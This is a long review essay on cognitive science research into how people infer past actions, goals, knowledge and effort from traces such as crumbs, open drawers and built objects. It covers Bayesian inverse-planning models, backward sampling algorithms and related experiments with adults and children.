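If people explain a scene by reconstructing walks, they should be able to tell how many walks produced it. In the third experiment, 40 adults saw 15 rooms with two piles of crumbs and rated whether one person or two had been there. A single visitor must have passed both piles on one sensible route, whereas two visitors could have left almost any pair of piles, since each had to pass only one. Because two visitors could have left their crumbs in so many other places, a single visitor is the better explanation when one direct route passes both piles.

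The model's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.76, compared with only 0.19 for a regression on surface features. The fit is clearly weaker than in the first experiment, where the correlation was 0.94. The model accounts for about 58% of the variation between rooms, down from 88%. The estimate is also imprecise because there were only 15 rooms, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.43 to 0.91.

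People's judgements differed most from the model's in rooms where the model's answer was "probably one" or "probably two". The typical gap in those rooms was about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 in the others. Lopez-Brau and colleagues suggest that people found it hard to weigh all the one-person explanations against all the two-person ones. This is plausible, but people may not have tried. They may have asked only whether one person could have visited both piles on a reasonable walk. That approach gives good answers in the clear cases but poor ones when both explanations are possible and one is more likely.

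Part of the disagreement may also come from the model. If two visitors each drop one pile at a random point on their own path, the probability that the piles land where they did is 1/|t₁| × 1/|t₂|. The model uses 1/(|t₁| + |t₂|) instead. For two walks of six steps, the first formula gives 1/36 and the second 1/12. People whose intuitions were closer to the first formula could differ from the model without being wrong. The third experiment is therefore decent evidence that people consider how many walks a scene requires, but much weaker evidence that they compare the probabilities as the model does.

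### From grid rooms to real rooms

All of these correlations measure agreement with a model. Nobody had walked through the rooms, so the experiments could not measure how often people are right about a real visitor. Psychologists who study what bedrooms and offices reveal about their occupants distinguish *cue validity*, the accuracy of a judgement based on a cue such as a cluttered desk, from *cue utilisation*, the way people use the cue, which is what the crumb experiments are about.

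The instructions also gave participants the model's main assumptions, including that the visitor was equally likely to use any door and went straight to a single goal. This cleanly tests whether people can reason from these assumptions, but in a real living room an observer has to decide whether to make them. The person with the cookie may have wandered to the window first, or come in to fetch two things, and crumbs beside the sofa would then be weaker evidence that they wanted to sit down.

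An earlier manuscript by Lopez-Brau and colleagues points out another simplification: the visitor has perfect knowledge of the room, and so has no reason to explore. The 2022 paper gives the example of a burglary in which a valuable object is missing from a closet and nothing else has been taken, but drawers and cabinets are open all over the house. An observer who assumes only that people move efficiently towards their goals can work out that the thieves went around opening drawers. To understand why, the observer has to consider what the thieves knew. They knew that the object was in the house but not where, so they searched for it.

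The simpler kind of reasoning, which psychologists call the *teleological stance*, explains actions by goals and physical constraints without considering beliefs. The crumb model needs only this kind of reasoning. An early abstract about the model had a more ambitious title, *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*, and gave the example of inferring from a chewed-up pencil that someone was anxious. According to the 2022 paper, the model can't yet make this inference. It would need to include how anxiety makes people more likely to chew things and how chewing marks wood. The sum over possible pasts would keep the same form, but both of its terms would be much harder to write down.

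The goals in the experiments were coloured squares, which had no meaning outside the room. Lopez-Brau and colleagues suggest replacing them with a work desk, an exercise bike and a television. From the same crumbs, an observer might then infer that the visitor was hard-working, sporty or tired. These conclusions go well beyond what the path shows, because one trip to the exercise bike is evidence of a goal but hardly of a lasting preference. People may reach such conclusions partly through stereotypes, which the model leaves out.

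Combining knowledge about minds with knowledge about objects may be difficult even for an animal that has some of both. Vervet monkeys live in complex groups and use different alarm calls for different predators. But in field research by Cheney and Seyfarth, vervets that came across a python's tracks did not infer that a python was in the nearby bush. Nor did they infer a leopard from a gazelle carcass in a tree, where leopards usually take their prey. They still failed after seeing the predator and the evidence together. Lopez-Brau and colleagues, who discuss this research, think the monkeys may be unable to combine the two kinds of knowledge. Another possibility is that they never understand how a python makes tracks, and so have no useful physical knowledge to combine. Ants follow scent trails and predators track prey, but Jara-Ettinger and Schachner note that it is unclear whether this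 involves flexible reasoning or a narrow, specialised skill.

### Seeing what happened to an object

People sometimes seem to see an object's past without deliberately reconstructing it. For example, they quickly recognise that a cookie with a scalloped gap in its edge has been bitten. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner describe an experiment by Chen and Scholl (2016) in which this impression changed what people saw. When a complete shape changed abruptly into the same shape with a "bite" missing, viewers saw the change happen gradually, as if something had moved into the shape. This is good evidence that the visual system itself is involved, because reasoning about a shape's past would not normally make someone see a movement that did not occur.

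In *Visual perception of shape altered by inferred causal history* (2016), Spröte, Schmidt and Fleming found that an apparent bite also changes how people judge the rest of an object. They start with the example of a bitten cookie and a croissant, which can have very similar outlines, although the hollow in the cookie looks like damage and the one in the croissant looks like part of its shape.

In the third experiment, the researchers made three versions of each of several unfamiliar shapes: one complete, one with a jagged bite missing, and one with a smooth-edged hollow in the same place. Participants marked the front and back of each shape. Their marks on the complete and bitten versions correlated at 0.89, but those on the bitten and smooth versions correlated at only 0.39, even though the bitten and smooth images were almost identical (their pixels correlated at 0.93). People were treating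 the bitten shape as a complete one that had lost a piece.

They did this without prompting. In an earlier experiment, Spröte and colleagues had asked people to place dots along the central axis of irregular shapes. Most participants wanted to know whether to include the missing part, and people compensated for the bites only when told to place the axis where it would have been in the original shape. Placing dots is also slow enough to allow some thought, and Spröte and colleagues leave open how much of the effect comes from vision and how much from knowledge about bites. The gradual change in Chen and Scholl's experiment is better evidence of fast perception, while the dots show that the inferred past affects later judgements.

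People can also tell how real objects have been deformed. In *Identifying shape transformations from photographs of real objects*, participants looked at photographs of things that someone had twisted, crumpled, bent or folded, and identified the transformation far more often than chance. The materials all deformed smoothly, so the result may not apply to things that splinter or shatter. *The causal future* calls the transformations an object has been through its *causal history*, and cites evidence that people can separate the features these transformations produced from those of the original shape.

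This kind of perception covers only part of what the crumb model does. According to Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, it seems to recover only recent events. People see that a cookie has been bitten, but they don't see the earlier mixing and baking. It is also not specifically social, because a can looks dented whether a person kicked it or a rock fell on it. An observer may quickly see what happened, but needs to know something about people to infer that whoever bit the cookie was hungry, or that whoever kicked the can was angry.

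### Combining several kinds of evidence

Crumbs in a hallway suggest that a roommate has been carrying food, but the sound of a dog chewing behind the door suggests that the dog is responsible. Wu, Brockbank and colleagues use this example in *Whodunnit?* to introduce an experiment on how people combine what they see with what they hear. They gave 90 adults 20 scenarios, each with a floor plan of a home and two suspects. One suspect had fetched a snack from the fridge or watched television, then returned to where they started. Participants saw the rooms afterwards, heard a recording of the footsteps and doors, or did both, and then used a slider to show which person they suspected.

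Wu and colleagues knew which person was responsible in each scenario, so they could score each response from 0 to 100 by how close the slider was to the correct end. Leaving it in the middle earned 50. Participants averaged about 61 with one kind of evidence and 69 with both. These scores measure accuracy, so they can't be compared directly with the correlations from the crumb experiments. Even a perfect reasoner would not have averaged 100, because some scenarios gave too little information to identify the person responsible. People can therefore follow a good model closely and still be wrong fairly often because the evidence is poor.

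In one scenario, the rooms looked the same before and after, so the visual evidence didn't help. The recording had sixteen steps to the fridge and sixteen back, which pointed to the person who had started farther away. In another, ten steps each way fitted both people equally well, but crumbs on the floor showed which person it was. Participants used the informative evidence in both cases.

Participants did worse when the two kinds of evidence seemed to conflict. One scenario had crumbs near the first suspect and a recording of 10 steps to the fridge but 22 back, so either person could have taken a roundabout route home. Participants who only heard the steps were more accurate than those who also saw the crumbs. Across all the scenarios, accuracy with both kinds of evidence correlated more strongly with accuracy with vision alone (0.75) than with sound alone (0.48). Wu and colleagues suggest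 that people may rely too much on what they see, perhaps because a pile of crumbs is easier to use than a count of footsteps. They also suggest that seeing the rooms may have made people less certain by making them think of more possible explanations.

Their model extends the crumb model to sound. It simulates many walks for each suspect, including the footsteps and door noises each walk would make, and checks how often the result matches the evidence. If the first suspect's walks match three times as often as the second's, the model gives the first suspect a probability of 0.75. The model's accuracy across scenarios and types of evidence correlated with people's at 0.87. The correlation was highest for vision alone (0.96) and lowest for sound alone (0.79), perhaps because people, unlike the model, sometimes lose count of footsteps. GPT-4, a 2023 language model that newer systems have since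 overtaken, had nearly the same overall accuracy as the participants, but its accuracy correlated with theirs at only 0.37, so it often succeeded on different problems than they did.

Additional evidence also helps computer models. *MARPLE* (2024), a set of similar puzzles about who did what in a household, reports that simulations with only vision did worst, and that sound and language each improved them. *Time-Reversed Imaging* (2026) argues that ordinary colour images contain too little information to determine what has just happened in a scene. It adds heat and ultraviolet images, which can show where someone has recently touched something. In the crumb model, each additional trace leaves fewer plausible paths, because a path has to be consistent with all the traces. For example, a warm patch on the sofa would rule out most of the walks to the desk.

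People can also infer what someone did from nonphysical evidence, such as praise or blame. The earlier manuscript on the crumb model suggests replacing the term for how actions leave traces with one for how actions lead to praise or blame. Davis, Allen and colleagues developed this idea in three experiments in *Inference from social evaluation*. In one, a person picked up a coffee on the way to the office, and participants inferred the person's route from how much praise a coworker gave. People usually praise effort, so a lot of praise suggests a long detour. Similarly, if Andrew blames George more than he blames Amanda for a failed group project, George probably put in less work. Davis and colleagues found that a Bayesian model predicted such inferences accurately, although they accept that participants may have used simpler shortcuts. A remark is also evidence about the person who makes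 it, so lavish praise from someone who praises everybody reveals little about the route.

Researchers can more easily tell whether people imagine possible events when they record more than people's final answers. In *Multimodal inference through mental simulation*, Beller, Xu and colleagues asked people to work out which of three holes a ball had fallen from, in a box full of obstacles. Depending on the condition, participants saw where the ball had landed, heard it hit the obstacles on the way down, or both. For a task of this kind, Beller, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Looking into the past*, also analysed response times and eye movements. A model that runs one simulation after another best accounted for people's answers, response times and eye movements. This is more direct evidence of mental reconstruction than the crumb experiments provide, but the task did not require people to infer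 a goal, because a falling ball has none.

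## How could a mind reconstruct the past with only a few simulations?

The crumb model adds up the probabilities of all the walks a visitor might have taken. No computer can list them all, because a visitor may wander in circles for any length of time, so Lopez-Brau and colleagues estimated the total by *rejection sampling*. Their program simulated visitors walking from a door to a goal and threw away every walk that missed the crumbs. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the program ran more than 300,000 walks for each goal in a room of seven by seven squares, which is surely more than people simulate in their heads when they look at such a room.

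More simulations are wasted as the scene gets more complicated. If one walk in a thousand passes the crumbs, ten simulated walks will all miss them 99% of the time. Suppose someone leaves six different lettered blocks half-stacked on a table. The blocks can be arranged in stacks in 4,051 ways, and a person spelling a word goes through only a few of them, so a simulated person will hardly ever produce the arrangement on the table. Chandra and colleagues found that even 1,000 simulated attempts sometimes never produced it. They propose an algorithm that gets usable answers from about ten samples per goal.

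### Tracing the path backwards

The observer in their basic problem sees a single still image, a *snapshot*, of a person at some position x on the way to an unknown goal g. The assumptions are those of the crumb model, except that the image, rather than a pile of crumbs, marks a random point on the path. Any path through x consists of a past that ends at x and a future that leads from x to the goal. The likelihood is therefore:

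P(x | g) = the sum, over every past and every future, of P(start) × P(past | g) × P(future | g) / (length of past + length of future)

The algorithm samples pasts and futures separately, so every path passes through x and none has to be rejected. The future is easy to sample by simulating the person from x onwards. The past is harder, because a person simulated from a random door will seldom arrive at x. The algorithm therefore builds the past backwards from x, choosing a square the person could have stepped from, then a square they could have reached that one from, and so on.

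Some of these squares are much more plausible than others. Suppose the goal is to the right. A person on the square to the left of x would step onto x with probability 0.9, but a person on the square to the right would do so with probability only 0.1, because that means moving away from the goal. Choosing the two squares equally often would use half the samples on an unlikely past, so the algorithm might choose the left square with probability 0.75. To keep this from distorting the answer, it multiplies the path's weight by the true probability of the step divided by the probability of choosing that square, which is 0.9/0.75 = 1.2 for the left square and 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 for the right. On average the two pasts still count for 0.9 and 0.1. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*.

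To decide when to stop, the algorithm uses a method called *Russian roulette*, in which it stops after each step with a fixed probability, such as one in ten, and gives more weight to the paths that survive. A fixed limit of, say, ten steps would leave out every longer past. With Russian roulette, a past of exactly twenty steps comes up with only 0.012 times the probability it would otherwise have, but its weight of about 82 cancels this out. The observer therefore doesn't need to assume a planning horizon, which is an advantage over the robot method of Shah and colleagues, whose results depend heavily on the horizon chosen.

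A backward path may still fail to reach a plausible starting point. If the observer knows that a driver started from a red house somewhere in the city, a path traced back through the streets will usually end at a house of another colour. To handle such cases, the algorithm first simulates some drivers forwards from red houses and stores their routes. When a backward path meets a stored route, the algorithm joins the two into a complete past.

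Chandra and colleagues took these techniques from computer graphics. To draw a lamplit room, a program has to add up the light that reaches each pixel of an imaginary camera. Most of the light from a lamp never enters the camera, so the program starts at the camera and follows rays back from surface to surface until they reach a lamp. In the analogy, the lamp is the person's starting point, each bounce is an action and the pixel is the observed state. Programmers have spent decades reducing the computation this takes, and most of their methods also work for reconstructing a person's actions. The main difference is that people choose their actions to reach a goal, so the algorithm has to repeat the work for every goal it considers.

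Reconstructing the past also requires knowing how sensible each step would have been. The earlier approach worked out the best action from every square in advance, which would waste computation on squares that no sampled path visits. For tasks with a single goal, Chandra and colleagues use a planner that calculates distances to the goal only when a path needs them, and keeps the results for later paths. Adding an irrelevant wing to the building should then require almost no extra computation.

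### How good are ten samples?

Chandra and colleagues tested the algorithm on three kinds of puzzle. In the first, a person in a seven-by-seven grid is heading for one of three gems. The second uses an eight-by-eight grid where doors block the way to the gems, and the person must fetch the right key first. If the image shows the person beside the green key, they probably want the blue gem behind the green door. The third uses six lettered blocks. Someone was spelling a word when a fire alarm made them leave, and the observer has to infer the word and which blocks the person had touched.

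The table compares the answers from ten samples per goal with the answer the backward method reached after 1,000. The measure is total variation distance, the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one answer into the other. It runs from 0 for identical answers to 1 for answers with nothing in common.

| Puzzle | Rejection sampling | Backward sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Gems, two possible doors | 0.063 | 0.026 |
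| Gems, starting anywhere | 0.159 | 0.054 |
| Keys, person holding no key | 0.409 | 0.108 |
| Keys, person holding pink key | 0.388 | 0.157 |
| Keys, person holding green key | 0.381 | 0.119 |
| Letter blocks | 0.985 | 0.358 |

Chandra and colleagues describe their method as up to 30,000 times more efficient, because ten samples replace 300,000. This overstates the gain in the simple grid, since the earlier researchers chose to run 300,000 walks and may not have needed so many. With two doors, ten rejection samples came within 0.063 of the settled answer. Sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so about 60 rejection samples would have been as accurate as ten backward samples.

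The case for backward sampling is much stronger with the blocks, where rejection sampling scored almost as badly as possible. But backward sampling's score of 0.358 means that a typical set of ten samples still puts more than a third of the probability on the wrong words. Someone who reasoned this way would often have a good idea of the word but would not be reliable.

Using the method's own output as the standard might also hide a systematic error. Chandra and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for the gems and keys with 10,000 rejection samples as the standard. Backward sampling was still closer in every case, but the distances for the keys were much larger, at 0.31 to 0.41. 10,000 rejection samples were probably too few for the estimates to converge, since the two methods' likelihoods were indistinguishable in a small grid where both could take 25,000 samples.

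For each of the three puzzles, 200 people judged snapshots, and their answers correlated strongly with the model's. The blocks puzzle comes closest to reasoning from a trace, since the person has left the room. In the other two, the observer sees the person, which makes the problem easier than reasoning from crumbs alone.

### What people compute and how they compute it

The agreement with people's judgements is weak evidence about whether they trace paths backwards. Rejection sampling and backward sampling estimate the same probabilities, so with enough samples they give the same answers, even though only backward sampling traces paths backwards.

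The neuroscientist David Marr separated these two matters in 1982. A *computational-level* account of a mental ability describes the problem the mind solves and what would count as a solution, and an *algorithmic-level* account describes the steps the mind takes to solve it. The crumb model is a computational-level account. Chandra and colleagues regard their model as a first step towards an algorithmic-level account, mainly because it needs so few samples. This is a reasonable argument against rejection sampling, but many other procedures also need little computation, including the shortcut of checking for detours.

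There is some direct evidence that people consider only a few possibilities at a time. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, asked 100 people to watch someone stacking lettered blocks and to type guesses at the word, which could be any English word of three to eight letters. The blocks allowed between 145 and 807 words, depending on the scenario. Chandra and colleagues' algorithm would have to work through all of them, because it samples paths but not goals. The model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposes words that would complete what is on the table, then drops those that would make the person's actions foolish. If someone has put *i* on top of *n* and *k*, the model might propose "pink". If they then put *t* on top of the *p*, it would drop "pink", because they have just buried a letter that word needs.

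The version of the model that kept only two hypotheses at a time matched people best, but its advantage was small. On a scale where 1 means identical guesses, versions of this model scored between 0.33 and 0.36, compared with 0.31 for a model that weighed every possible word and 0.30 to 0.32 for one that only completed words. The researchers also excluded 175 of the 800 sets of responses because the participants had never updated their guesses or never removed any. Excluding them was reasonable because they had not followed the instructions, but leaving out people who don't discard guesses also favours a model that does.

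Response times and eye movements can distinguish models that give the same answers. Beller and colleagues compared two models in their ball-drop experiment, which had 30 people and 150 trials. One model simulates the same number of drops from every hole. The other simulates a drop from a promising hole, measures the remaining uncertainty, and continues only if necessary. The models' answers correlated almost equally well with people's, at 0.91 and 0.92. But the selective model's predictions of response time correlated with people's at 0.75, and the other model's at only 0.23. Some of this came from a group of very easy trials. Without them, the selective model's correlation fell to 0.37, still higher than the other model's. People also mostly ignored the obstacles that a ball from an implausible hole would have hit, as the selective model predicted.

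People seem to concentrate on likely causes, but both models simulate the ball forwards, from hole to floor, so comparing them doesn't show whether people can simulate it backwards. A crumb experiment could test this by adding doors on the far side of the room. Someone who simulates visitors from each door would have more walks to try and should take longer, whereas someone who works back from the crumbs would rarely reach the extra doors. The order of eye movements might also help, since backward tracing should lead the eyes from the crumbs towards the doors. But crumbs attract attention anyway, and the selective model also starts from the hole nearest the ball, so an early look at the crumbs would be weak evidence of backward tracing.

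Chandra and colleagues hope to run an eye-tracking study. *Eye-tracking causality* (Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) is a good precedent. In that study, people judged whether one billiard ball had caused another to go through a gate. Their eyes followed the path the second ball would have taken if the first had not been there, which shows that gaze can reveal a path people only imagine.

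It is less clear how imagining the past relates to imagining the future. Smith and Vul compared them in *Looking forwards and backwards* (2014), using physical tasks that differed only in whether people predicted what would happen or inferred what had happened. Average performance was similar, but answers about the past varied more. That would fit with people using the same mental process for both and finding the past harder to sample, but neither of the two specific ways Smith and Vul tried to connect the tasks fully explained the results.

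People could also save effort by making each simulation simpler. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) propose in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* that people start with an almost empty mental picture and add an object only when the imagined path is about to hit it. People then don't have to simulate the full scene to find out which objects matter, as they would in theories where they first choose the best simplified picture. The researchers tested the idea on earlier experiments in which people planned a route through a maze and had to move the mouse over each wall to reveal it. In two such experiments, their model's predictions of which walls people would reveal correlated with the data at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for a model that picks the most useful simplification.

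These people were planning their own routes forwards, but hidden walls would also suit an experiment with crumbs. If everything in the room except the crumbs started out covered, the order in which people uncovered the squares would show fairly directly whether they worked outwards from the crumbs or inwards from the doors.

### Adding bodies and gravity

The crumb model needs hardly any physics, because the crumbs land where the visitor is. Most traces depend on more than where a person was. To understand why a tower fell, an observer has to know what hands can do and how blocks move when someone pulls one out. Several recent models therefore combine *intuitive psychology*, people's everyday understanding of minds, with *intuitive physics*, their everyday understanding of objects. The models differ in how much the observer sees.

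*Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that interprets motion in animations of two shapes, which push objects around and may help or obstruct each other, in the style of Heider and Simmel's film. The model guesses each shape's goal, its strength and its attitude to the other, simulates what would happen, and revises the guess using the stretch where the simulation differs most from the animation. Its judgements of goals correlated with people's at 0.82, while alternatives without a physics simulation stayed below 0.6. It did poorly when the shapes' goals were to take the same object to different places, identifying 59% of the goals in these scenes, against 76% for people. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that people probably don't run so many simulations when they perceive such scenes in real time.

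*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) keeps physics and psychology in separate programs that exchange information. In its example, which also starts from an observed action, a character jumps on its way to a target, and a screen hides the space below the jump. The physics program works out whether walking or jumping would reach the target, with and without a wall behind the screen. The psychology program then uses these results to work out what the character would choose.

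Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching the target adds 5 to a character's utility, walking subtracts 1 and jumping subtracts 3. If there is no wall, both movements succeed and a softmax-rational character with β = 1 jumps only 12% of the time. If there is a wall, walking fails and the character jumps 95% of the time. An observer who initially thought a wall was as likely as not should be about 89% sure there is one after seeing the character jump. This shows that a physics program with no representation of desires could work with a separate psychology program that has no representation of walls. The demonstration included no new experiments on people, so it is not evidence that the mind is built like this.

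The psychologists Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) make more use of static scenes in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*. Their model plans at three levels: which block to pick up or put down, how the hands move, and how the blocks then move under gravity. It treats plans that take less energy as more likely. In one puzzle, the easiest plan is to pull out a red block and let the blocks resting on it drop into their final places. In some trials, people saw someone's first move and inferred the goal, but in others they saw only pictures of the blocks before and after, and judged which of two first moves the person had made. Across both kinds of trial, the model's preferences correlated with those of 60 people at 0.88. When another 60 people judged from before-and-after pictures whether someone had used one hand or two, the correlation was 0.93.

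The model also predicted response times moderately well in both experiments. People answered faster when the model found the two options further apart (correlations of −0.54 and −0.59). In the experiment on hands, a version without gravity predicted response times just as well. These correlations are weaker evidence about people's mental steps than the ones in the ball-drop experiment, since almost any procedure takes longer when the options are close. Shah, Saeed and colleagues accordingly present the model as a computational-level account. They mention traces as a possible extension. The main obstacle is that someone who finds a collapsed tower has not seen how it stood before.

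Working backwards from a single picture would show what came before it, but physics is hard to reverse. Chandra and colleagues faced this problem in 2023 when they applied their snapshot algorithm to a cart that moves left and right to keep a pole upright. The algorithm had to infer from one still image how fast the cart and the pole were moving. Rejection sampling can't do this, because positions vary continuously and a simulated cart has no chance of passing through exactly the observed one. Backward sampling could, but only after the researchers had trained a neural network to estimate what came just before each state. Its answers looked sensible (a nearly fallen pole was falling fast, with the cart moving quickly to catch it), although the researchers did not compare them with people's. A broken vase would be harder, because many different falls end in much the same heap of pieces.

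## What do people learn from visible effort and from objects left as signals?

A visitor may work out exactly how somebody stacked a house of cards without knowing how much that person cared about it. Most people would guess that the builder cared a good deal, because the work is slow and fiddly. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, trace such guesses to an assumption that people make about each other from early childhood, namely that others act only when they expect the reward to outweigh the cost:

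utility of a plan = reward of the outcome − cost of the actions

Someone who reasons this way chooses the plan with the highest utility, or does nothing if every plan has negative utility. An observer who sees a person carry out a plan can therefore conclude that the person expected the reward to be at least as large as the cost.

How much the observer learns depends on how much effort the action took. Suppose the observer knows only that the reward is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 10.

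| Cost of the plan | Reward, if the person goes ahead | Reward, if the person doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 10, average 6 | 0 to 2, average 1 |
| 8 | 8 to 10, average 9 | 0 to 8, average 4 |

When someone carries out a plan that takes a lot of effort, this is strong evidence that the reward is high, whereas carrying out an easy plan is compatible with almost any reward. When someone doesn't carry out a plan, this is more informative if the plan was easy. If a picture has hung crooked for a year above a desk where somebody works every day, that person probably doesn't mind, because straightening it takes a second. A cracked ceiling in the same room is much weaker evidence of indifference, because it is harder to fix.

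The limits in the table are softer in the full model, which treats people as softmax-rational, so they sometimes do things that are not quite worth the trouble. The model describes how people think others choose, which is different from how others actually choose. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues accept that economists have found many situations in which people don't maximise utility, but argue that assuming they do works well enough in everyday life, much as everyday ideas about physics do.

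### A carefully arranged room

Suppose someone has arranged four hundred books by colour. This would take most people an afternoon, so the result was presumably worth that much time to them. The effort doesn't show what they liked about the result, but comparing colour order with other arrangements helps. Sorting the books by author would have taken about as long and made them easier to find, so this person probably cared more about how the shelves look than about finding books.

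Hurwitz and Schachner, in *People use inverse planning to rationally seek social information from objects*, found that people consider the alternatives when judging how much a choice will reveal about someone. Participants who wanted to learn about a stranger saw two sets of objects. The stranger had chosen one object from each set, and participants decided which choice they would rather see. They favoured sets that offered a greater range. For example, we can learn little about a tenant from a grey carpet if every flat in the building came with one.

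The inference from effort to caring can go wrong in several ways. A hotel guest who finds the towels folded into swans would be wrong to think that the cleaner loves swans. The reward the cleaner expected was a wage, so the swans are better evidence of what the manager wants. Effort made out of duty to a relative or a landlord misleads in the same way. Habit is a harder case, because someone who learned to make a bed tightly in the army may do it every morning without weighing anything up. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues limit their theory to intentional behaviour, which excludes habits, and they say that cultural norms may complicate it in ways they don't consider.

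An action may also be less of a burden than it looks. A florist can arrange in a minute a vase that would take somebody else half an hour, and a person who enjoys jigsaws finds the hours spent on one little or no burden. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues allow for actions that are rewarding in themselves, but think that people turn to this explanation only when they can't explain the action as a burden accepted for a rewarding outcome. An observer who reasons this way will sometimes overestimate how much a hobbyist wants the finished puzzle.

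Finally, people decide what to do based on the effort they expect. If someone expected a flat-pack wardrobe to take one hour to build and it took six, their decision to start shows only that they wanted the wardrobe more than the hour. Their decision to finish shows no more than that, because after five hours they had only one hour of work left.

Young children allow for some of these complications. In one experiment that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues review, five-year-olds saw two puppets choose cookies from a low box over crackers on a high one. One puppet liked crackers better and the other liked both equally. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried. The puppet with no preference had reason to choose whatever was easier to reach, but the other needed a different reason to pass up the crackers, such as being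 unable to climb. In another experiment, two-year-olds saw two puppets refuse to help a parent with a toy. The children judged the puppet that had earlier struggled with the toy to be nicer than the one that had found it easy, presumably because helping would have taken it more effort.

### Judging effort from the finished object

These children watched the puppets choose, but someone who finds only the result has to estimate the effort from the object itself. Gweon, Asaba and Bennett-Pierre (2017), in *Reverse-engineering the process*, tested whether people can do this with toy blocks. To check whether judgements of difficulty track real building times, they first had one group of adults rate how difficult various structures would be to build, another estimate the building times, and a small third group build them. Ratings of difficulty correlated with estimated times at 0.92, and estimated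 times with actual times at 0.78, although people generally overestimated the times.

Preschoolers then saw pairs of photographs showing the blocks before and after two characters had built something, and said which structure was easier or harder to make. The first group had 25 children aged 4.1 to 5.4. In a replication, two more groups of 35, aged 4.0 to 5.8, each saw only some of the pairs, so each child answered fewer questions. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

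| What differed within the pair | Correct, first study | Correct, repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Ten blocks in a row or in a tower | 81% | 86% |
| Two long blocks or ten small ones, stacked to the same height | 80% | 86% |
| The same towers, built by one person or by two | 81% | 77% |
| The same towers, started from scratch or nearly finished | 42% | 57% |
| Five red blocks from a box of mostly red or mostly blue ones | 57% | 63% |

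Children also did better than chance on three other pairs, which differed in the number of blocks or in stability. Adults were nearly perfect on everything. The preschoolers were not just judging by size, since the row and the tower contained the same ten blocks. But they struggled when the finished objects were identical and differed only in the work needed to make them. The exception was the comparison between one builder and two, where the photographs showed the builders.

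The pair with the half-finished towers raises a problem for adults too. The adults in the study could see where each builder had started, but someone who walks into a room usually doesn't know how it looked before. A tenant in a furnished flat may have spent an afternoon hanging the pictures, or they may already have been there when the tenant moved in.

*Explaining intuitive difficulty judgments by modeling physical effort and risk* (Yildirim, Saeed and colleagues, 2019) separates the minimum work needed to move objects into place from the risk that a slight slip will ruin the result. Its model computes the work with a motion planner and the risk with noisy physics simulations. Together, the two predicted people's judgements of difficulty and building time better than either did alone. A house of cards takes little work to build because the cards are so light, but the risk of ruining it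 is high, which is presumably why it looks as if it took so much care.

### Open drawers and missing grains of rice

The amount of effort can also show what somebody knew. Someone who knows where the scissors are opens one drawer, while someone who doesn't may open them all. In *The Signature of All Things*, Pelz, Schulz and Jara-Ettinger (2020) showed 35 children between 4.0 and 6.8 years old pairs of pictures of dressers with different drawers open, and asked them to match a picture to one of five descriptions. In the descriptions, the person had known exactly where something was, had known roughly, had had no idea, had not known at first and then remembered, or had only been playing.

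The number of open drawers is evidence of whether a searcher knew where to look. Suppose someone searches a six-drawer dresser for scissors, closes no drawers along the way, and stops on finding them. If they have no idea where the scissors are and open drawers in random order, any number of open drawers from one to six is equally likely, with a probability of 1/6. If they know which drawer holds the scissors, they leave exactly one open. A single open drawer therefore favours knowledge over ignorance by 6 to 1, and two open drawers rule out exact knowledge.

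*The Signature of All Things* reports that the children's answers resembled the predictions of a Bayesian model that infers the unseen search from the drawers. The study goes further than the crumb experiments, in which people inferred where visitors had come from, where they were going and how many there had been, but not what they knew. It tested 35 children whose ages spanned nearly three years, so it is better evidence that children in this range can make such inferences than of when they begin to.

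An observer who finds no trace of an action has to consider whether it would have left one. In *What happened here?*, Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2021) found that children take into account how hard evidence would have been to conceal when they interpret its absence. In the materials Lopez-Brau describes, someone who lifts an upside-down cup full of rice and puts it back will probably leave some grains on the table, but they can lift a cup holding a few large rocks and leave nothing behind.

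Suppose, with invented numbers, that lifting the cup of rice leaves visible grains on the table nine times in ten, and that an observer starts with a 50% probability that somebody has lifted it. A clean table lowers that probability to 9%. Lifting the cup of rocks leaves no trace, so a clean table next to it leaves the probability at 50%. A clean floor is good evidence of careful residents because careless ones would probably have left a mess.

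### Copied designs and toys on high shelves

Two people who own the same unusual lamp may have the same taste, or one may have copied the other. In *Children use inverse planning to detect social transmission in design of artifacts*, Pesowski, Quy and colleagues asked whether children suspect copying whenever two things look alike or also consider why people might have arrived at the same design independently.

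In Pesowski and colleagues' first experiment, 52 children aged seven to nine saw pairs of toy railway tracks. Two puppets had each built one to get a train from one house to another as fast as possible. Two people asked for the fastest route will often both choose the shortest one, but they are unlikely to invent the same pointless detour. The children's answers fit this reasoning. They suspected copying in 67% of trials with inefficient tracks and 33% of trials with efficient ones, counting identical and differing pairs together. The researchers also placed a barrier on some of the boards, which made a roundabout track the shortest one possible. Children were then less inclined to suspect copying when both puppets had built this track.

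The second, simpler experiment tested 160 children aged four and five. Each child built a tool to press a button inside a box, choosing one of ten differently shaped rods, and a puppet then built the same tool. The box had either a round hole that let every rod through or a star-shaped hole that only the star-shaped rod would fit. Children said 69% of the time that the puppet had copied them when the hole was round, and 40% of the time when it was star-shaped.

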